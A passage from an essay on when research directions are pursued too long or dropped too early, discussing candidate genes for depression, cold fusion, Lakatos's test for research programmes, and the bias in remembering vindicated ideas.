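The 20% chance of detecting a real effect was probably an overestimate, because later studies found that a typical variant changes the odds of depression by only about 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small from a common variant, researchers would need about 36,000 people with depression and as many without it. Researchers could also try different measures of depression and stress until one gave a significant result, which would raise the false-positive rate above 5%.

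In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*, Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) finally ran a test large enough to settle the matter. They examined the 18 genes that researchers had studied most for depression, using samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people. They specified their analyses in advance and tried several definitions of depression and of stress. They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants was linked to depression, alone or in combination with stress. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

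That last comparison is the most damaging, because if the researchers' biological reasoning had helped them pick genes, their choices should have done better than other genes even if most of the individual claims were wrong. The results discredited the candidate genes and the method of choosing them, but not the broader claim that genes affect depression. Researchers who scanned the whole genome without preselecting genes, and who used much stricter standards for a positive result, had already found dozens of links that replicated. A 2025 study by an international consortium reported 697 links.

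Reviewers understood the objection and asked for replications, but many of the replications had the same faults as the originals. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes a general version of this problem. Scientists may think that studies agree because a finding is true, when they agree because they share techniques, assumptions, data and even people. The paper also cites evidence that when a star life scientist dies early, the star's regular collaborators publish less in the field, while outsiders publish more, bring in different approaches and attract unusually many citations. This suggests that established researchers can keep a field moving in one direction without anyone making a bad argument for it.

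Candidate genes for depression are the clearest case here of a direction researchers pursued too long. The early studies were defensible because scanning whole genomes was impractical then. By about 2010, researchers knew the main flaw and had a working alternative, so another study of a few hundred people was hardly worth running.

### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at the University of Utah. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium. They said the jar gave off more heat than chemical reactions could produce. If they had been right, they would have found a nearly limitless source of energy.

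Critics objected mainly that most laboratories that tried the experiment couldn't reproduce the heat, and that the jar gave off far too little radiation. Ordinary deuterium fusion that produces one watt of heat should release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone in the room, but Fleischmann and Pons reported only tens of thousands. This ruled out ordinary fusion as the source of the heat, so supporters had to propose an unknown nuclear process. The failed replications were a more basic problem, since there might have been no extra heat to explain.

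A panel for the US Department of Energy reported in November 1989 that the evidence for cold fusion wasn't persuasive. It recommended against a special research programme but, as few people remember, supported modest funding for carefully focused experiments. In 2004, the department had 18 reviewers look at the evidence again. They were about evenly split over whether the experiments produced unexplained heat, but about two-thirds were unconvinced that any nuclear reaction had occurred. Nearly all thought that funding agencies should consider well-designed proposals on specific questions.

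After most physicists had dropped cold fusion, a small group carried on. The state of Utah spent about $5 million on an institute that closed in 1991. Until 1998, Toyota funded a laboratory in France where Fleischmann and Pons worked for several years. Neither the institute nor the laboratory developed a procedure that others could follow to produce excess heat reliably.

In 2015 Google began funding a new investigation of cold fusion because the idea might have been dismissed too early. The project involved around 30 researchers and cost about $10 million. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) reported no evidence of the effect, but the team had built better instruments for measuring heat and learned more about metals that absorb large amounts of hydrogen. In 2025 some of the same researchers fired deuterium at palladium and reported that loading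 the metal with extra deuterium raised the rate of ordinary fusion by about 15%. The apparatus used vastly more energy than it released, so this result doesn't vindicate the claims of 1989, though it did come from investigating them.

Cold fusion shows a weakness in the rule for continuing a project, because unlimited clean energy would be so valuable that even a tiny chance of success seems to justify the cost. A funder should instead ask how much the next experiment could change the estimate of that chance. If supporters can explain every failure by saying that the palladium hadn't absorbed enough deuterium, another failure will change it very little. The Google team had trouble reaching and maintaining the high deuterium levels that some claims require, so its results don't rule out every version of cold fusion. But after 30 years, a funder could reasonably expect supporters to provide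 a recipe themselves.

Whether people pursued cold fusion too long depends on who they were and how much they spent. Utah's institute was a mistake, because the state paid for a whole programme before anyone had confirmed the basic result. Google's project was much easier to defend, because its researchers used new instruments, published their findings and could expect to learn something useful even if they found no evidence of fusion.

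### Lakatos's test

Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to explain how scientists can tell a promising direction from a failing one without expecting every new theory to be right from the start. He thought scientists should judge a research programme, or series of related theories, over time. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The core of Wegener's programme was the claim that continents move, while his views on what forces moved them belonged to the belt.

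Any research programme can survive a failed prediction by changing its auxiliary hypotheses, so Lakatos judged programmes by what those changes achieved. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and some of these turn out to be correct. It is degenerating if its supporters only explain away results after they appear. He thought critics should be lenient with young programmes, which might need decades before their predictions succeed.

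The table applies his test to the five directions, first when critics were judging them and then later.

| Direction | Record when critics judged it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial theory of ulcers, early 1950s | Early claims hadn't replicated | Antibiotics cured ulcers that otherwise kept coming back |
| Neural networks, 1969 | Success on simple tasks, poor results on harder ones | Far better results with more layers, data and computing power |
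| Continental drift, late 1920s | Much matching evidence, but a wrong speed for Greenland | The magnetic stripes appeared as predicted |
| Candidate genes for depression, 2011 | Many positive first reports, few replications | The most-studied genes did no better than others |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | Most laboratories couldn't reproduce the heat | No reliable recipe after 30 years |

Reviewers could sort the directions correctly using the last column, but they have to decide before that information is available. The middle column helps much less. The bacterial theory's record in the early 1950s was about as poor as cold fusion's in 1989, and leniency would have protected both. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, similarly objected that if supporters may wait for a programme to recover, they can always ask to wait a little longer, so the test never gives grounds for stopping.

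Lakatos accepted that a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its record, but he thought journals could refuse to publish its papers and funders could refuse to pay for it. This is somewhat firmer advice for funders, although following it could have ended the bacterial theory just as effectively as Palmer's study was supposed to.

The test is more useful if the reviewer also asks supporters what they predict next and how hard that would be to check. In 1955, a supporter of the bacterial theory could have predicted that a silver stain would reveal bacteria in many ulcer patients, and anyone with a microscope could have checked. In 2011, a supporter of candidate genes could have predicted that the favourite genes would do better than others in a large sample. Checking then would have shown that the prediction was false eight years sooner.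 Supporters of cold fusion had more trouble saying which jars would produce heat and when.

Neural networks and continental drift are harder cases because the decisive tests needed equipment that didn't exist yet. In such cases, a reviewer can suggest keeping a few people on the problem and looking again when the equipment improves. This takes few resources, and somebody will still understand the direction when proper tests become possible.

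### What the famous cases leave out

People once called neural networks a dead end, but a researcher who cites this to defend the lie detector against the same criticism offers hardly any evidence for it. People remember neural networks and continental drift because they eventually succeeded, and rarely talk about the many rejected ideas that were simply wrong.

The number of famous vindications doesn't show how often rejected ideas are good, because it also depends on how many of the good ones were revived. Suppose critics rejected 1,000 directions, 50 of them were sound, and researchers later revived half of the sound ones. That would produce 25 famous vindications. If 200 had been sound and researchers had revived only one in eight of those, there would also be 25, even though the chance that a rejected direction was sound would be 20% instead of 5%.

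Radomski and colleagues think scientists rarely abandon a whole hypothesis too early, because some of them usually keep defending a good idea, which leads to a controversy. That seems plausible for theories with many supporters. It is harder to know whether it holds for an idea that one student dropped after a discouraging review, since nobody would have recorded the loss.

Hostile criticism isn't a sign that a research direction is sound. If 5% of new directions are sound, and experts ridicule 80% of the sound ones and 90% of the rest, a ridiculed direction has about a 4.5% chance of being sound, slightly below the 5% for all new directions. Ridicule would be evidence for a direction only if experts ridiculed a larger share of sound directions than of unsound ones. The famous cases of ridiculed ideas that turned out to be right can't show this, because they include only sound ideas.

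To estimate how often rejected ideas are sound, somebody would have to choose the ideas before knowing how they turned out. The studies of rejected manuscripts and grant applications did this, but they counted citations and later grants instead of checking whether the ideas worked. A funder could get closer by listing directions that a field gave up ten years ago, picking 20 at random and paying for the cheapest informative test of each. If none worked, and the tests were good enough to detect a sound idea, the funder could be fairly confident that fewer than about one in seven of the listed directions were sound. If three or four worked, the field would have good reason to look through the rest of the list.
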